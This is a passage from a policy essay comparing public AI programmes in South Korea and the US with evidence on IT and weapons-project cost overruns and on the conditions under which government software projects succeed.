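South Korea decided to fund companies instead. In June 2025 the government began a contest in which it would lend several teams GPUs and data, judge their models every few months and eliminate teams until two remained. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*, the goal was to reach about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best systems.

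In the first cut, in January 2026, the ministry kept only three of the five teams instead of the planned four, amid a dispute over how far some candidates relied on foreign technology. It dropped the internet company Naver and the AI company NC AI, then offered a place to new or returning teams. Neither company returned, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reported. The start-up Motif Technologies eventually took the place.

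The ministry eliminated Motif, although by August its model ranked highest in the contest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives scores of 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research.

The ministry had allotted 40 marks to benchmarks, 35 to experts' opinions and 25 to users' opinions. It said Motif was weaker on usability and practical application, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The best and worst teams were only four marks apart on the benchmarks. The ministry also asked the index's publisher whether any team had trained its model to the test, and the publisher found no evidence of it.

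Motif objected, but in October the ministry still listed only the other three teams. The ministry's choice makes much more sense as a way to get Korean firms using Korean models than as a way to match the world's best models, since SK Telecom already had large commercial customers and Upstage had a deal with a web portal.

When the ministry announced the August results, it said that Korea was catching up, but the best team left in the contest was further behind the world's top model than the best Korean team had been in January. 이 gives the figures in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. In January the top model in the world had scored 51 and the best Korean one 32, a gap of 19 points. In August they scored 63 and 47, a gap of 16, but the 47 was scored by Motif, which was eliminated. The best remaining team was 26 points behind the leader.

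In October the vice minister who had announced the narrower gap said it had widened since April, when Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos. The government now wants to start a separate programme in early 2027 to build a frontier model, and has asked the National Assembly for 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Most of the money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs, according to *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진* (조, 2026). The existing contest would continue, with more emphasis on industrial use.

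The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University as saying that users may prefer the new programme's model if it succeeds, which would leave the older project with little purpose. Segye Ilbo's *‘독파모’ 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다* reports a complaint from an employee of a start-up in the contest that firms alone bear the risk when the government changes its plans. The vice minister replied that the project had been chasing a moving target from the start. That is true, since the 95 per cent target was measured against models released in the previous six months, but the ministry chose that target itself.

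The remaining teams are still improving. In November, LG released a new version of its model to the public. 이's *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* reported that, in LG's own tests, the model beat a lightweight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on three of four measures and lost to GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, on three of four. The ministry will choose the final two teams in February 2027.

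### The Genesis Mission

The United States has relied most on companies. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which the order called comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But nobody has asked the Department of Energy to build the world's most capable general model. Its task is to speed up research by combining its supercomputers, scientific data and AI into what its web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since updated) calls "a single integrated system".

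So far the Genesis Mission has mostly distributed research money and released tools. It had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In October 2026, 12 of the larger projects shared $159 million. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* lists work on fusion, rare-earth extraction and particle accelerators, and an attempt to cut the design time for specialised chips from months to minutes. The laboratories have also published free instructions that help AI coding tools with scientific work.

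The department is also developing its own model, Genesis-Science-1, with the AI company Arcee, and anyone will be able to download it. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reported in August that the department was still asking outsiders to contribute to the model's initial training, so nobody can yet compare it with other models.

Companies provide much of the rest. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, names Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* puts the companies' total at $2.5 billion by late November, when about 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion. The companies' figure covers computing time and access to models, presumably valued at the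 prices they charge customers, so it is not equivalent to cash the department could spend freely.

Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that it was "limited by funding".

Soon after the order, Zhang predicted this trouble in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, noting that the order qualified its promises six times with "subject to available appropriations". He argues that the American state owned the Manhattan Project's land, plants and patents, but now buys services from technology companies that it does not control or even understand.

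Zhang makes the Manhattan Project sound more self-sufficient than it was, since contractors ran its main plants and Los Alamos. He also underrates the Energy Department, whose laboratories' record with supercomputers suggests that it understands what it is buying.

But he is right about the models. In 1945 the government could have replaced DuPont and kept the reactors. If an AI company withdraws its model or the credits run out, the department keeps only what its researchers have produced by then. The department could run Genesis-Science-1 on its own machines indefinitely, which would reduce this dependence, but only for work that the model can do as well as the companies' products.

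### Money and competence

The two programmes of the 1980s had enough money to pursue the ideas available at the time. Doubling Fuchi's budget would have produced more inferences per second, and doubling DARPA's might have made Martin Marietta's autonomous truck faster, but neither increase would have produced the methods that researchers discovered later.

The recent programmes had a working method but lacked the money to use it at the largest scale. Apertus was trained with less than a fifth of the compute that Meta reported for its biggest Llama model, released over a year earlier. In South Korea, renting GPUs for the three remaining teams for six months would cost about 120 billion won (roughly $90 million), according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. The government is now asking for almost 40 times as much for its frontier programme, which suggests it considers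 the earlier sum far too small.

Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute probably came closer to matching the leading AI developers than any of these programmes. In September 2023 its Falcon 180B topped a popular ranking of downloadable models, but it was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. The institute had trained it on computers rented from Amazon.

Teams with similar resources got very different results, so money does not explain everything. Apertus scored well below a Llama model of the same size, and Motif, a start-up with a small research staff, beat LG and SK Telecom. Private firms also differ in this way, so the differences are not evidence that public bodies are less competent. The Swiss engineers could run a training job on thousands of processors, which few organisations of any kind can do. Their results were weakest in the later stages of training, where companies had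 more experience and fewer self-imposed limits.

No public body has had both the leading companies' level of funding and a free choice of data and staff, so these cases cannot show how well a public body would do with both. South Korea may come closer if the National Assembly approves its frontier programme. The programme's budget includes 25 billion won to attract 20 leading researchers from abroad, a little over $900,000 each, which is far below the tens of millions Cowen had in mind.

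## How large the difference is across many projects

The cases so far include successes and failures in both software and hardware, so a writer could support either view by choosing among them. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, and his colleague Alexander Budzier have collected much larger samples. Their data suggest that a typical IT project keeps closer to its budget than a typical aerospace project, but that the worst IT projects go much further over budget than the worst aerospace projects.

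### Average overruns

In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) reported an average cost overrun of 27 per cent across 1,471 IT projects. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) gathered data on 5,392 projects that ended between 2002 and 2014. They had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of these. The average overrun was 80 per cent, but the median project cost almost exactly what its managers had forecast.

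*The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* gives comparable figures for other types of project. In the table below, the mean for IT comes from the 2022 sample, and the share of IT projects more than 50 per cent over comes from *How Big Things Get Done*, by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner.

| Type of project | Mean overrun | On budget or below | More than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 159% | 0% | 78% |
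| IT | 80% | About half | 18% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 9% | 42% |
| Healthcare buildings | 19% | 50% | 11% |
| Solar power | 1% | 61% | 0% |

Nuclear power plants and nuclear waste storage have higher average cost overruns than IT, at 120 per cent and 238 per cent. Aerospace has a lower average than IT, but aerospace projects are much less likely than IT projects to finish within budget and more than twice as likely to exceed their budgets by half or more.

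This comparison is partly unfair to aerospace because most of the IT projects were small, with half estimated at less than about $700,000. But larger IT projects show a similar pattern. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) studied 1,355 public IT projects with average budgets of $130 million. The typical project had no cost overrun and finished 24 per cent late.

A project can stay within budget and still fail. Budzier and Flyvbjerg also found that half of public IT projects over the previous four years had lost an average of 75 per cent of their budgets. A project that loses most of its budget may spend less than planned because it delivers much less.

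### How much a few disasters matter

The effect of the worst projects on an average is easy to work out. If a share *p* of projects has a mean overrun of *T*, and the rest have a mean of *R*, then:

overall mean = *pT* + (1 − *p*)*R*

In the 2011 sample, one project in six had an average overrun of 200 per cent, and the overall mean was 27 per cent. So:

27 = (1/6 × 200) + (5/6 × *R*)

*R* = (27 − 33.3) ÷ 0.833 = −7.6

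The other five-sixths of the projects therefore cost on average about 8 per cent less than estimated, so the average overrun comes entirely from the disasters.

The book's figures imply a similar result. The 18 per cent of IT projects that ran more than 50 per cent over budget had an average overrun of 447 per cent. Even if every other project had finished exactly on budget, the mean overrun across all IT projects would be about 80 per cent (0.18 × 447).

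For aerospace, 42 per cent of projects ran more than half over budget and the overall mean was 60 per cent:

60 = 0.42*T* + 0.58*R*

The Olympics study's table does not give *T*, but its other columns put an upper limit on it. If the remaining 58 per cent of projects had been on budget on average, *T* would be 143 per cent. But only 9 per cent of all the projects were on budget or below, and another 49 per cent ran over by up to half. *R* is therefore almost certainly above zero and *T* below 143 per cent, which is less than a third of the figure for IT.

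An official approving a new aircraft should expect an overrun and can set money aside for it. This works less well for an IT system, because the project will probably not need a reserve of 27 per cent, and a reserve of that size will hardly help in the one case in six that goes badly wrong.

Aerospace is only one kind of hardware, and *How Big Things Get Done* lists defence projects, large dams and nuclear plants among the projects prone to extreme overruns. The Manhattan Project overran by roughly 340 per cent and the SBIRS missile-warning satellites by nearly 300 per cent, so government hardware projects can go as badly wrong as the worst IT projects.

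### What a power law means

In the 2022 sample, 495 projects, or about one in nine, cost more than twice their estimates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that above this point the costs follow a power law, in which the number of projects falls by the same proportion each time the cost ratio doubles. On their best fit, the share of these projects that cost more than *x* times the estimate is:

(*x* ÷ 2)<sup>−1.3</sup>

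About 41 per cent of the projects that cost at least twice their estimates should therefore cost at least four times their estimates, and 41 per cent of those should cost at least eight times. Projects that cost more than ten times their estimates were even more common than this curve predicts.

In a normal distribution, such as that of people's heights, extreme values become rarer at an accelerating rate, so nobody is twice the average height. Budzier and Flyvbjerg calculated that if public IT costs followed a normal distribution, more than 99 per cent of projects would end up between 30 per cent under budget and 25 per cent over. But in their sample, 18 per cent ran more than 25 per cent over, typically by 130 per cent.

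When costs follow a power law, a sample's average depends heavily on whether it includes a giant overrun. This may be one reason why published average overruns for IT differ so much. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's average was 27 per cent in 2011, a study by McKinsey and Oxford found 45 per cent for large projects in 2012, and the average in the 2022 sample was 80 per cent. The samples also covered different projects, which may explain some of the difference.

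Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared IT with 22 other types of project and found that IT had the most extreme tail of overruns. They measured this with an exponent like the 1.3 in the formula above, where a lower value means more extreme overruns. If the exponent is 1 or below, the average overrun never settles on a stable value, however many projects a researcher adds. IT was the only type in that range. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* gives its exponent as 0.92.

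The 2025 paper calls this infinite risk, which is true of the fitted curve but not of any real budget, because funders eventually stop paying. The 2022 sample also left out cancelled projects, because organisations rarely record what they would have cost. A failure like the FBI's Virtual Case File would therefore have been excluded, so IT's true record is probably worse than these figures suggest.

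Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one forces changes in others. In 2022 they tested this on a simulated system of 300 components. In each of 5,000 runs, one component overran by a random amount and passed the overrun on to the components connected to it. The total costs followed a power law. But they chose the pattern of connections themselves, including one component linked to 75 others, and did not test the explanation on real projects. A warship's parts also depend on one another, so the simulation does not explain why overruns should be worse in IT than in hardware.

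The 2025 paper suggests that another cause is how much IT is custom-made. This is hard to reconcile with the 2012 data on public projects, in which 26 per cent of standard software projects ran more than 25 per cent over budget, compared with 18 per cent of custom ones. Agencies often customise standard packages heavily, which might explain the difference, but the published figures do not show whether they did so in these projects.

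### Public and private IT

If private companies have the same trouble with IT, the failures of government systems are at least partly due to problems with software projects in general. The 2022 sample allows a direct comparison because it records both the sector and the overrun for 2,759 public and 1,748 private projects.

| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | $1.7 million | $0.4 million |
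| Mean overrun | 110% | 40% |
| Median overrun | 0% | −10% |
| Actual cost of the worst project, as a multiple of its estimate | 240 | 280 |

Average overruns are an unreliable comparison here, although the public average is much worse. The worst private project, a small job to customise workflow software, was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. That one job raises the average private overrun from about 24 to 40 per cent, because every project counts equally, whatever its size. Flyvbjerg and colleagues instead compared the extreme overruns of US federal projects with those of private companies, and found no statistically significant difference.

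The companies in the sample may also perform better than most. The researchers asked 367 firms for data and only 29 agreed, some of them consultancies that supplied records of their clients' projects. Firms with poor results had good reason to refuse. Federal agencies had less choice, because they had to report their costs to the White House budget office, and the researchers obtained those records under freedom of information law.

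Government IT may well be somewhat worse than private IT, but the evidence for a large gap is weak. Private ownership does not prevent budget overruns in other large projects either. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), an overview by Flyvbjerg, reports that nine out of ten very large projects exceed their budgets, that overruns occur in both private and public projects, and that the problem has not improved in 70 years.

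### The claim that 13 per cent succeed

A much bleaker figure for government software often appears in policy debates. In 2020 the federal technology team 18F published a guide stating, based on Standish research, that only 13 per cent of large government software projects succeed. Nextgov's *18F Says 6 Core Concepts Can Reduce Risk in Federal Tech Projects* (2020) repeated the figure, and Jaquith (2025), in *De-risking Custom Technology Projects*, presented material from the same research to Vermont legislators.

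The figure comes from the Standish Group, a research firm known for its "Chaos" reports on IT projects. According to a footnote in 18F's *De-risking Guide*, the figure covers projects worth at least $6 million in Europe and the United States. A project counts as a success if it was "completed satisfactorily, on time, and within budget". Elsewhere in the guide, 18F cites a 2015 Standish report called *Haze*.

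By this definition a project has to meet all three conditions, so a good system that arrives a month late does not count. The Manhattan Project would fail because of its cost, and the GPS III satellites because of their delays. Only 9 per cent of the aerospace projects in the Olympics study were within budget, so at most 9 per cent could pass. Across all project types in Flyvbjerg's database, 8.5 per cent met both their budgets and their schedules. The samples differ, but a 13 per cent success rate is not evidence that software does worse than other kinds of project.

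Laurens Eveleens and Chris Verhoef, two Dutch computer scientists, criticised the Standish definitions in the magazine IEEE Software in 2010. They argued that the definitions measure how accurate the original forecasts were, but count errors in only one direction. Suppose two teams each build a system for $10 million. Under the definitions, the team that forecast $9 million fails and the team that forecast $20 million succeeds, although its forecast was much less accurate. Budzier and Flyvbjerg cite this work as showing that adopting the definitions harms an organisation, presumably because managers learn to inflate their estimates.

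Budzier and Flyvbjerg add that Standish has never been open about how it collects its data. An earlier Standish report found almost no successes among projects above $6 million, a threshold based on size and not on whether the customer is a government. Large software projects may still fail more often than small ones, but the 13 per cent figure cannot show how often governments fail compared with companies.

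### Recent weapons programmes

The Pentagon's current weapons programmes are weak evidence that the American government is good at hardware. GAO found in June 2026 that the most expensive ones have consistently exceeded their estimated costs and delivery dates since 1990. The following month, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reviewed 104 programmes on which the Pentagon expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion.

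Of the 72 major programmes with cost data, 46 had become more expensive in the past year, by $122 billion in total, and 16 had become cheaper. These changes cover only one year and include decisions to buy more, such as extra aircraft carriers, so they are not directly comparable with Flyvbjerg's overruns.

Major programmes that have already delivered a usable weapon took about 11 years on average to do so, and the expected average for the whole group is now just over 12. GAO thinks this average will rise further because six programmes have yet to set a new delivery date, and eight others have postponed tests or production decisions without changing the delivery dates that depend on them.

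The Constellation-class frigate, unrelated to NASA's Moon programme of the same name, is one of the clearest recent failures. The Navy planned to buy 20 of these ships but cut the order to two in November 2025, after years of design changes. GAO had earlier urged the Navy to check that the design was complete before starting the second ship. By March 2026 the Navy was reviewing the first two ships as well and had told the shipyard to stop ordering materials for them. It planned to spend $2 billion on finding the yard other work and on training and keeping its staff.

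The Army also cancelled the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle with a large gun, after more than seven years of development. GAO attributes both decisions, and the recommendation to cancel the GPS control software, to long delays caused by development problems that the programmes could not overcome. Starting to build a ship before finishing its design is much the same mistake as starting to write OCX's code before finishing the engineering.

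Software caused some of the delays in GAO's assessment, as on the F-35, so hardware is not responsible for all of them. But GAO also found that immature technology often slowed programmes. Since 2018 the Pentagon has put 40 programmes on a faster route meant to take no more than five years, and 18 of them started with technology that was not ready. The F-15EX, a new version of a fighter that first flew in 1972, took the same route with proven technology and reached full production within five years.

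## Why the software projects went worse

In the projects that failed, the government usually had no engineers who could direct the work, and few people had used an early version before everything depended on the finished one. Both problems can also ruin hardware projects, but they do more damage in software because progress is harder to see and because systems for benefits or insurance are often harder projects.

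### Six conditions

The table scores 15 projects. A goal counts as stable if officials settled the main things a system had to do and kept to them. A physical test means engineers could check the result against something outside the software, such as the path of an aircraft. A project had in-house technical direction if the government, or a laboratory it funded, had engineers who could judge the contractors' work and change it. Delivery in stages counts only if people used early versions for real work or tested them in a realistic trial.

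| Project | Stable goal | Physical test | In-house direction | Few, expert users | Little old software | Delivery in stages | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Worked, far over budget |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worked |
| SAGE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Worked, a year late |
| Shuttle flight software | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worked |
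| Nuclear weapons codes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Four of six worked |
| GPS control system (OCX) | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Cancelled |
| Upgrades to the older GPS system | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Work, with fewer functions |
| F-35 aircraft software | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | In use, years late |
| FBI Virtual Case File | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Abandoned |
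| Sentinel under Lockheed | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Stopped half-finished |
| Sentinel in-house | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Worked, late |
| HealthCare.gov, first build | No | No | No | No | No | No | Failed at launch |
| HealthCare.gov, repair | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Worked |
| Universal Credit, first build | No | No | No | No | No | No | Mostly written off |
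| Universal Credit, second build | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Worked, years late |

These scores are judgements made after the outcomes were known, and several rows describe two attempts at the same system, so the exact counts mean little. The table omits the AI programmes of the 1980s because they lacked science that no arrangement of staff or contracts could have supplied.

In-house direction best distinguishes the projects that succeeded from those that failed. All eight projects that had it succeeded, except for two of the six weapons codes. Of the seven without it, only the GPS upgrades and the F-35 produced software that stayed in service. Staged delivery distinguishes them almost as well, since all five projects that fully used it succeeded. The Manhattan Project succeeded without staged delivery, but at a cost that would have ended most other projects.

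The physical test, the kind of users and the amount of old software mainly show how hard a job was. The FBI, the American health agency CMS and Britain's DWP had at most part of one advantage in these areas on either attempt, yet their second attempts produced working systems. Different people directed the work the second time, and the goal had also settled by then. A settled goal was not enough by itself, because Lockheed had one on Sentinel and did not succeed.

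The Manhattan Project and Apollo therefore differ from a benefits website in almost every column. OCX is a fairer comparison with them because it had expert users and real satellites to test against, but it still failed.

The table has no column for money, although a shortage of it helped to sink NASA's Constellation programme.

### What is different about software

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's main operating system in the 1960s, argued in his 1986 paper "No Silver Bullet" that four properties make software permanently hard to build. He also chaired a Pentagon task force on military software, and the report of the Defense Science Board (1987) reprints much of his argument.

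One property that makes software difficult is its complexity. A large building repeats the same windows and beams, but programmers combine similar parts into one that they reuse. A larger program therefore has more distinct parts, and the number of ways they can affect one another grows faster than the program does.

Brooks also described a property of software he called conformity. Programmers have to fit their work to rules and systems that different people designed at different times, often for no shared reason, whereas physicists expect to find simple laws beneath a complicated world.

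People also ask for more changes to software, because it carries out the functions they most often want to alter and altering it looks easy. The owner of a building asks for fewer changes because moving a wall is obviously expensive.

Finally, software is invisible. A client can look at a floor plan and notice that a room is missing. Describing a program takes several overlapping diagrams, such as one of its data and one of the order in which things happen, and none of them looks like the finished product.

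Conformity, the need to fit rules and systems set by other institutions, separates the projects that went badly from those that went well better than complexity does, because SAGE and the Shuttle's software were among the most complex programs of their time. HealthCare.gov had to match the records of several agencies and the rules of 36 states, while the Shuttle's programmers mostly had to satisfy the laws of motion.

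The Apollo guidance computer is a good test of whether software projects go worse because software is easy to change. Its programs were woven by hand, so a late change meant making new hardware, and managers had a strong reason to refuse one. On the Shuttle, NASA used a change board to impose some of the same discipline, but CMS had no such restraint on HealthCare.gov.

Software is invisible, which helps explain why even the outside reviewers of OCX misjudged its completion date by years. Unfinished work can go unnoticed in hardware programmes too, as the Navy found when it began building frigates before completing their design, but an official without an engineering degree can at least see whether a ship's hull has been built.

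All software has these properties, including software that private companies build, so they cannot explain why one attempt at Sentinel failed and the next succeeded. They do explain why a lack of engineers hurts a software project so badly, because someone has to notice what is missing without a plan that shows it.

### Requirements, contracts and budgets

Officials who fix the requirements at the start have to know what people need before anyone has used the system. Brooks's task force thought this was impossible for a large system, however hard users tried. It complained that a Pentagon directive "essentially forbids" building a prototype before settling the specification. It wanted the Pentagon to pay competing companies for the time they spent writing specifications and building prototypes that users could try, and then to hold a competition to build the real system.

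The Air Force did something similar on OCX, but took the competing prototypes as a reason to sign the main contract early. Prototypes can help officials learn what users want, but officials still need to understand what a prototype leaves out. The OCX prototypes left out much of the security work.

Three decades later, the Defense Science Board's *Design and Acquisition of Software for Defense Systems* (2018) found that the Pentagon still mostly used requirements-first development. Contractors knew they were about 15 years behind the best commercial practice. Many said they could not change because their contracts required documents and reviews designed for the requirements-first approach.

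The Defense Science Board recommended iterative development but acknowledged that it had found no authoritative study showing that the method was better. One experiment with ten teams using each approach found no difference in quality. A review of 29 other studies reported 29 per cent lower costs and, less plausibly, a 400 per cent improvement in job satisfaction. The board thought the studies varied too much to generalise from, and based its recommendation partly on how many software companies had switched.

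The failures in the table are also a reason for caution, since Raytheon, SAIC and the first builders of HealthCare.gov all developed their software in cycles. None of them had people using the early versions for their real work.

Short cycles also suit some software better than others. The 2018 board thought the F-35's sensor software should change often, perhaps even between missions, but that functions affecting flight safety should rarely change and needed rigorous acceptance tests. In *Too Critical to Fail*, Patt criticises the F-35 for keeping its core software in a mostly requirements-first process that can take years to deliver an update. His criticism is fair for the sensors but weaker for the flight controls.

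Another common complaint is that contracts are too large. According to the Niskanen Center, agencies often bundle a whole modernisation into one contract, and the company then writes hundreds of pages of requirements to protect itself against later changes. But CMS split the work on HealthCare.gov into separate contracts, and nobody made the parts work together. Smaller contracts help only if the government can act as the systems integrator or knows how to supervise one.

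The way agencies fund software also harms it, but more slowly. American agencies usually pay for developing software from one type of fund and for maintaining it from another. Pahlka (2024) argues in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* that this leads agencies to treat software as a project that ends. They assemble a large team, accept the system, lose most of the people who understand it, and eventually ask Congress for another large sum to replace it. She would rather fund a smaller team permanently, which she says costs less in the long run.

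She illustrates the saving with graphs she describes as fictional, so they are not evidence of its size. The Shuttle's software group and the team maintaining the older GPS system do show how useful it is to keep people together. But the Virtual Case File and the first HealthCare.gov failed before anyone had to maintain them, so the split in funding can't have directly caused their failures.

Neglect may explain why replacement projects become so large, because an agency that neglects its old systems for long enough has to replace many at once. In 2005 the Air Force began the Expeditionary Combat Support System, meant to replace more than 200 older systems. The Niskanen Center reports that the Air Force had spent $1.03 billion by the time it gave up in 2012. Finishing a quarter of the original plan would have cost another $1.1 billion.

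### Buying software without understanding it

Pahlka attributes the shortage of expertise to leaders of both parties, who from the 1960s, and especially in the 1990s, mistakenly saw digital technology as a set of tools to be bought. The government therefore trained purchasing experts instead of hiring people who understood software.

The table supports her point about expertise, but the contrast between buying and making is too simple. Contractors wrote the Shuttle's software and built most of Apollo, and NASA succeeded because its own engineers could judge their work.

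Brooks's task force wanted the Pentagon to write less of its own software. The number of military officers qualified in software had stayed about the same for a decade while the work grew exponentially, and the task force did not expect the services to outbid companies for more specialists. It therefore advised the services to use their few qualified officers to supervise contractors. On the best-run projects, the number of government specialists was about 10 per cent of the number of contractor staff, with a range of 5 to 15 per cent. By that rule, the FBI would have needed between 7 and 20 specialists to supervise the 135 or so people Lockheed had on Sentinel.

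The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has worked this way since 2012. The 2018 board reports that the agency owns the tools for building and testing its software and buys programmers' time from companies by the hour. Contractors write most of the code, but agency staff take part every day. The drawbacks are that the agency needs highly trained managers and that contractors have little reason to invest in new technology when they do not own the result.

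An agency can also use its expertise to avoid custom software. The Social Security Administration spent more than $400 million on the telephone system it bought from Verizon. In 2024 it assigned a small team with a clear leader to replace it. The team brought in outside engineers and purchasing specialists as needed, tested a standard Amazon cloud service on live calls, and launched in 48 days. The Niskanen Center credits the team's methods, but the task had also become easier because companies by then sold a finished product that did most of what the agency needed.

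It is unclear whether people can remain good judges of software if they never write any. NASA's engineers had built rockets themselves. FBI executives had reason to doubt Lockheed's forecasts because their own staff had built a working prototype. These examples suggest that an agency should build at least some of its own software.

### Oversight that adds procedure

According to the Belfer Center, the usual response to a large failure is to spend more money and add more bureaucracy, without asking why the existing bureaucracy did not prevent it. Each new committee or report may be reasonable, but together they make it safest for officials to follow the approved plan, even after learning that it is wrong. For example, the law requires a special board to review changes to requirements in a major weapons programme, a process the 2018 task force called "the opposite of Agile".

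But procedure also protected some of the best software in the table. NASA's change boards for the Shuttle could make sensible decisions because they included people who understood the programs.

The failed projects had years of warnings. CMS received them about HealthCare.gov and the Air Force received them about OCX, but managers could carry on as before. One reviewer who understands the work and can stop it is probably more useful than many committees that can only ask for reports.

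### Four decades of the same advice

When Brooks's task force met, the Pentagon already had many reports on its software, including one from 1982 that summarised 26 earlier studies. The task force found that most of their recommendations were sound but that officials had carried out few of them.

Another panel of advisers joked in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB SWAP Supporting Documents* (2019) that it could have reprinted the 1987 report because that one "pretty much said it all". In its main report, *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019), the panel asked for purchasing rules designed for software that changes continuously. Pahlka was one of the panel's six members, so the report is not independent support for her views.

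Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DIB Calls for Revamped View of Software Development, Acquisition* describes the Defense Innovation Board's favourite example of success, an Air Force unit called Kessel Run. The unit worked with a small business rather than a large defence contractor, in a technology office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rather than on a base. It supplied software to Air Force units around the world. The board's examples of failure included the F-35's logistics system.

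This time the Pentagon acted on more of the advice. In 2020 it created a separate set of rules for buying software, called the software acquisition pathway. Under these rules, a programme should show that its software works in practice within about a year of first spending money, then update it at least annually. Congress also let a small number of programmes pay for development and maintenance from one budget. GAO's *Software Acquisition* (2023) found that the Pentagon was at least partly carrying out all 17 recommendations that the two boards had made since 2018. Much of that work may still have been unfinished, but the record was better than the one Brooks found.

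In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the pathway the preferred route for new software, including software inside weapons. That November he announced a wider overhaul, which favoured commercial products and gave the managers of related programmes more authority to move money between them. President Trump had meanwhile ordered simpler purchasing regulations for the whole federal government. These reforms deal with many of the complaints about requirements and contracts.

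New rules allow an agency to deliver software in stages, but its staff still have to decide what to build first and recognise when it does not work. The rules do much less to provide people who can do this. The 2018 board wanted a fund to hire and train at least 500 software acquisition experts a year. Axios' *The Pentagon's software-hardware tug of war* (2025) reported that a commission of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, still found that the Pentagon lacked "sufficient software expertise". The government closed its technology consultancy, 18F, that same month.

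### Air traffic control

The Advanced Automation System, which is not in the table, was an attempt to replace the computers and screens that American air traffic controllers used. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began planning it in 1981 and gave IBM the main contract in 1988.

By the six conditions, the FAA's Advanced Automation System looked much like OCX. Its users were trained specialists, and engineers could test the software against the movements of real aircraft. But it had to replace an old system that could not stop working, and the FAA had too few people who could control the design. Controllers kept asking for changes, especially to the electronic version of the paper strips they used to track flights. The FAA also required that the system be down for no more than about three seconds a year. It planned to deliver the system in parts, but the first big part was enormous.

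The result was also much like OCX. By 1994 the expected cost had risen from $2.5 billion to around $7 billion, the work was years behind schedule, and the FAA cancelled most of it. The contractor, IBM's federal systems business, had written the Shuttle's software, so inexperience with critical software doesn't explain the failure.

This is only a weak test of the table, since the outcome was known in advance. The FAA's work before and after the failure is more informative. In the 1980s it had moved its existing air traffic program onto newer computers. After 1994 it replaced the controllers' screens first and kept the old program running behind them. It finished replacing that program in 2015, several years late, but did so in steps that controllers could use.

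The FAA is now trying again on a larger scale. In 2025 Congress provided $12.5 billion towards a new air traffic control system, and the FAA hired the contractor Peraton as systems integrator, aiming to finish by the end of 2028. Much of the early work is replacing radars, radios and copper telephone lines. Judging by past projects, this hardware work will probably go better than the new software meant to connect everything, unless the FAA keeps its own engineers who can challenge Peraton and brings the software into use a few sites at a time.

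### Whether AI coding tools remove the constraint

Brooks thought that programmers already spent most of their time deciding what a program should do and checking that the design was right. AI tools would therefore leave most of the work unchanged if they only sped up coding.

The gain from programming tools depends on how many stages of the work they can take over. Benington estimated that a program like SAGE would take 130 engineer-years, 10 of them for writing the instructions, so a machine that wrote them instantly would have saved less than 8 per cent. If it had also written the detailed coding specifications and done all the testing, 40 engineer-years of higher-level specification would have remained, and the team would have finished in about a third of the time.

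Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With the most advanced tools, adopters wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 180 per cent more sets of changes, but they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software.

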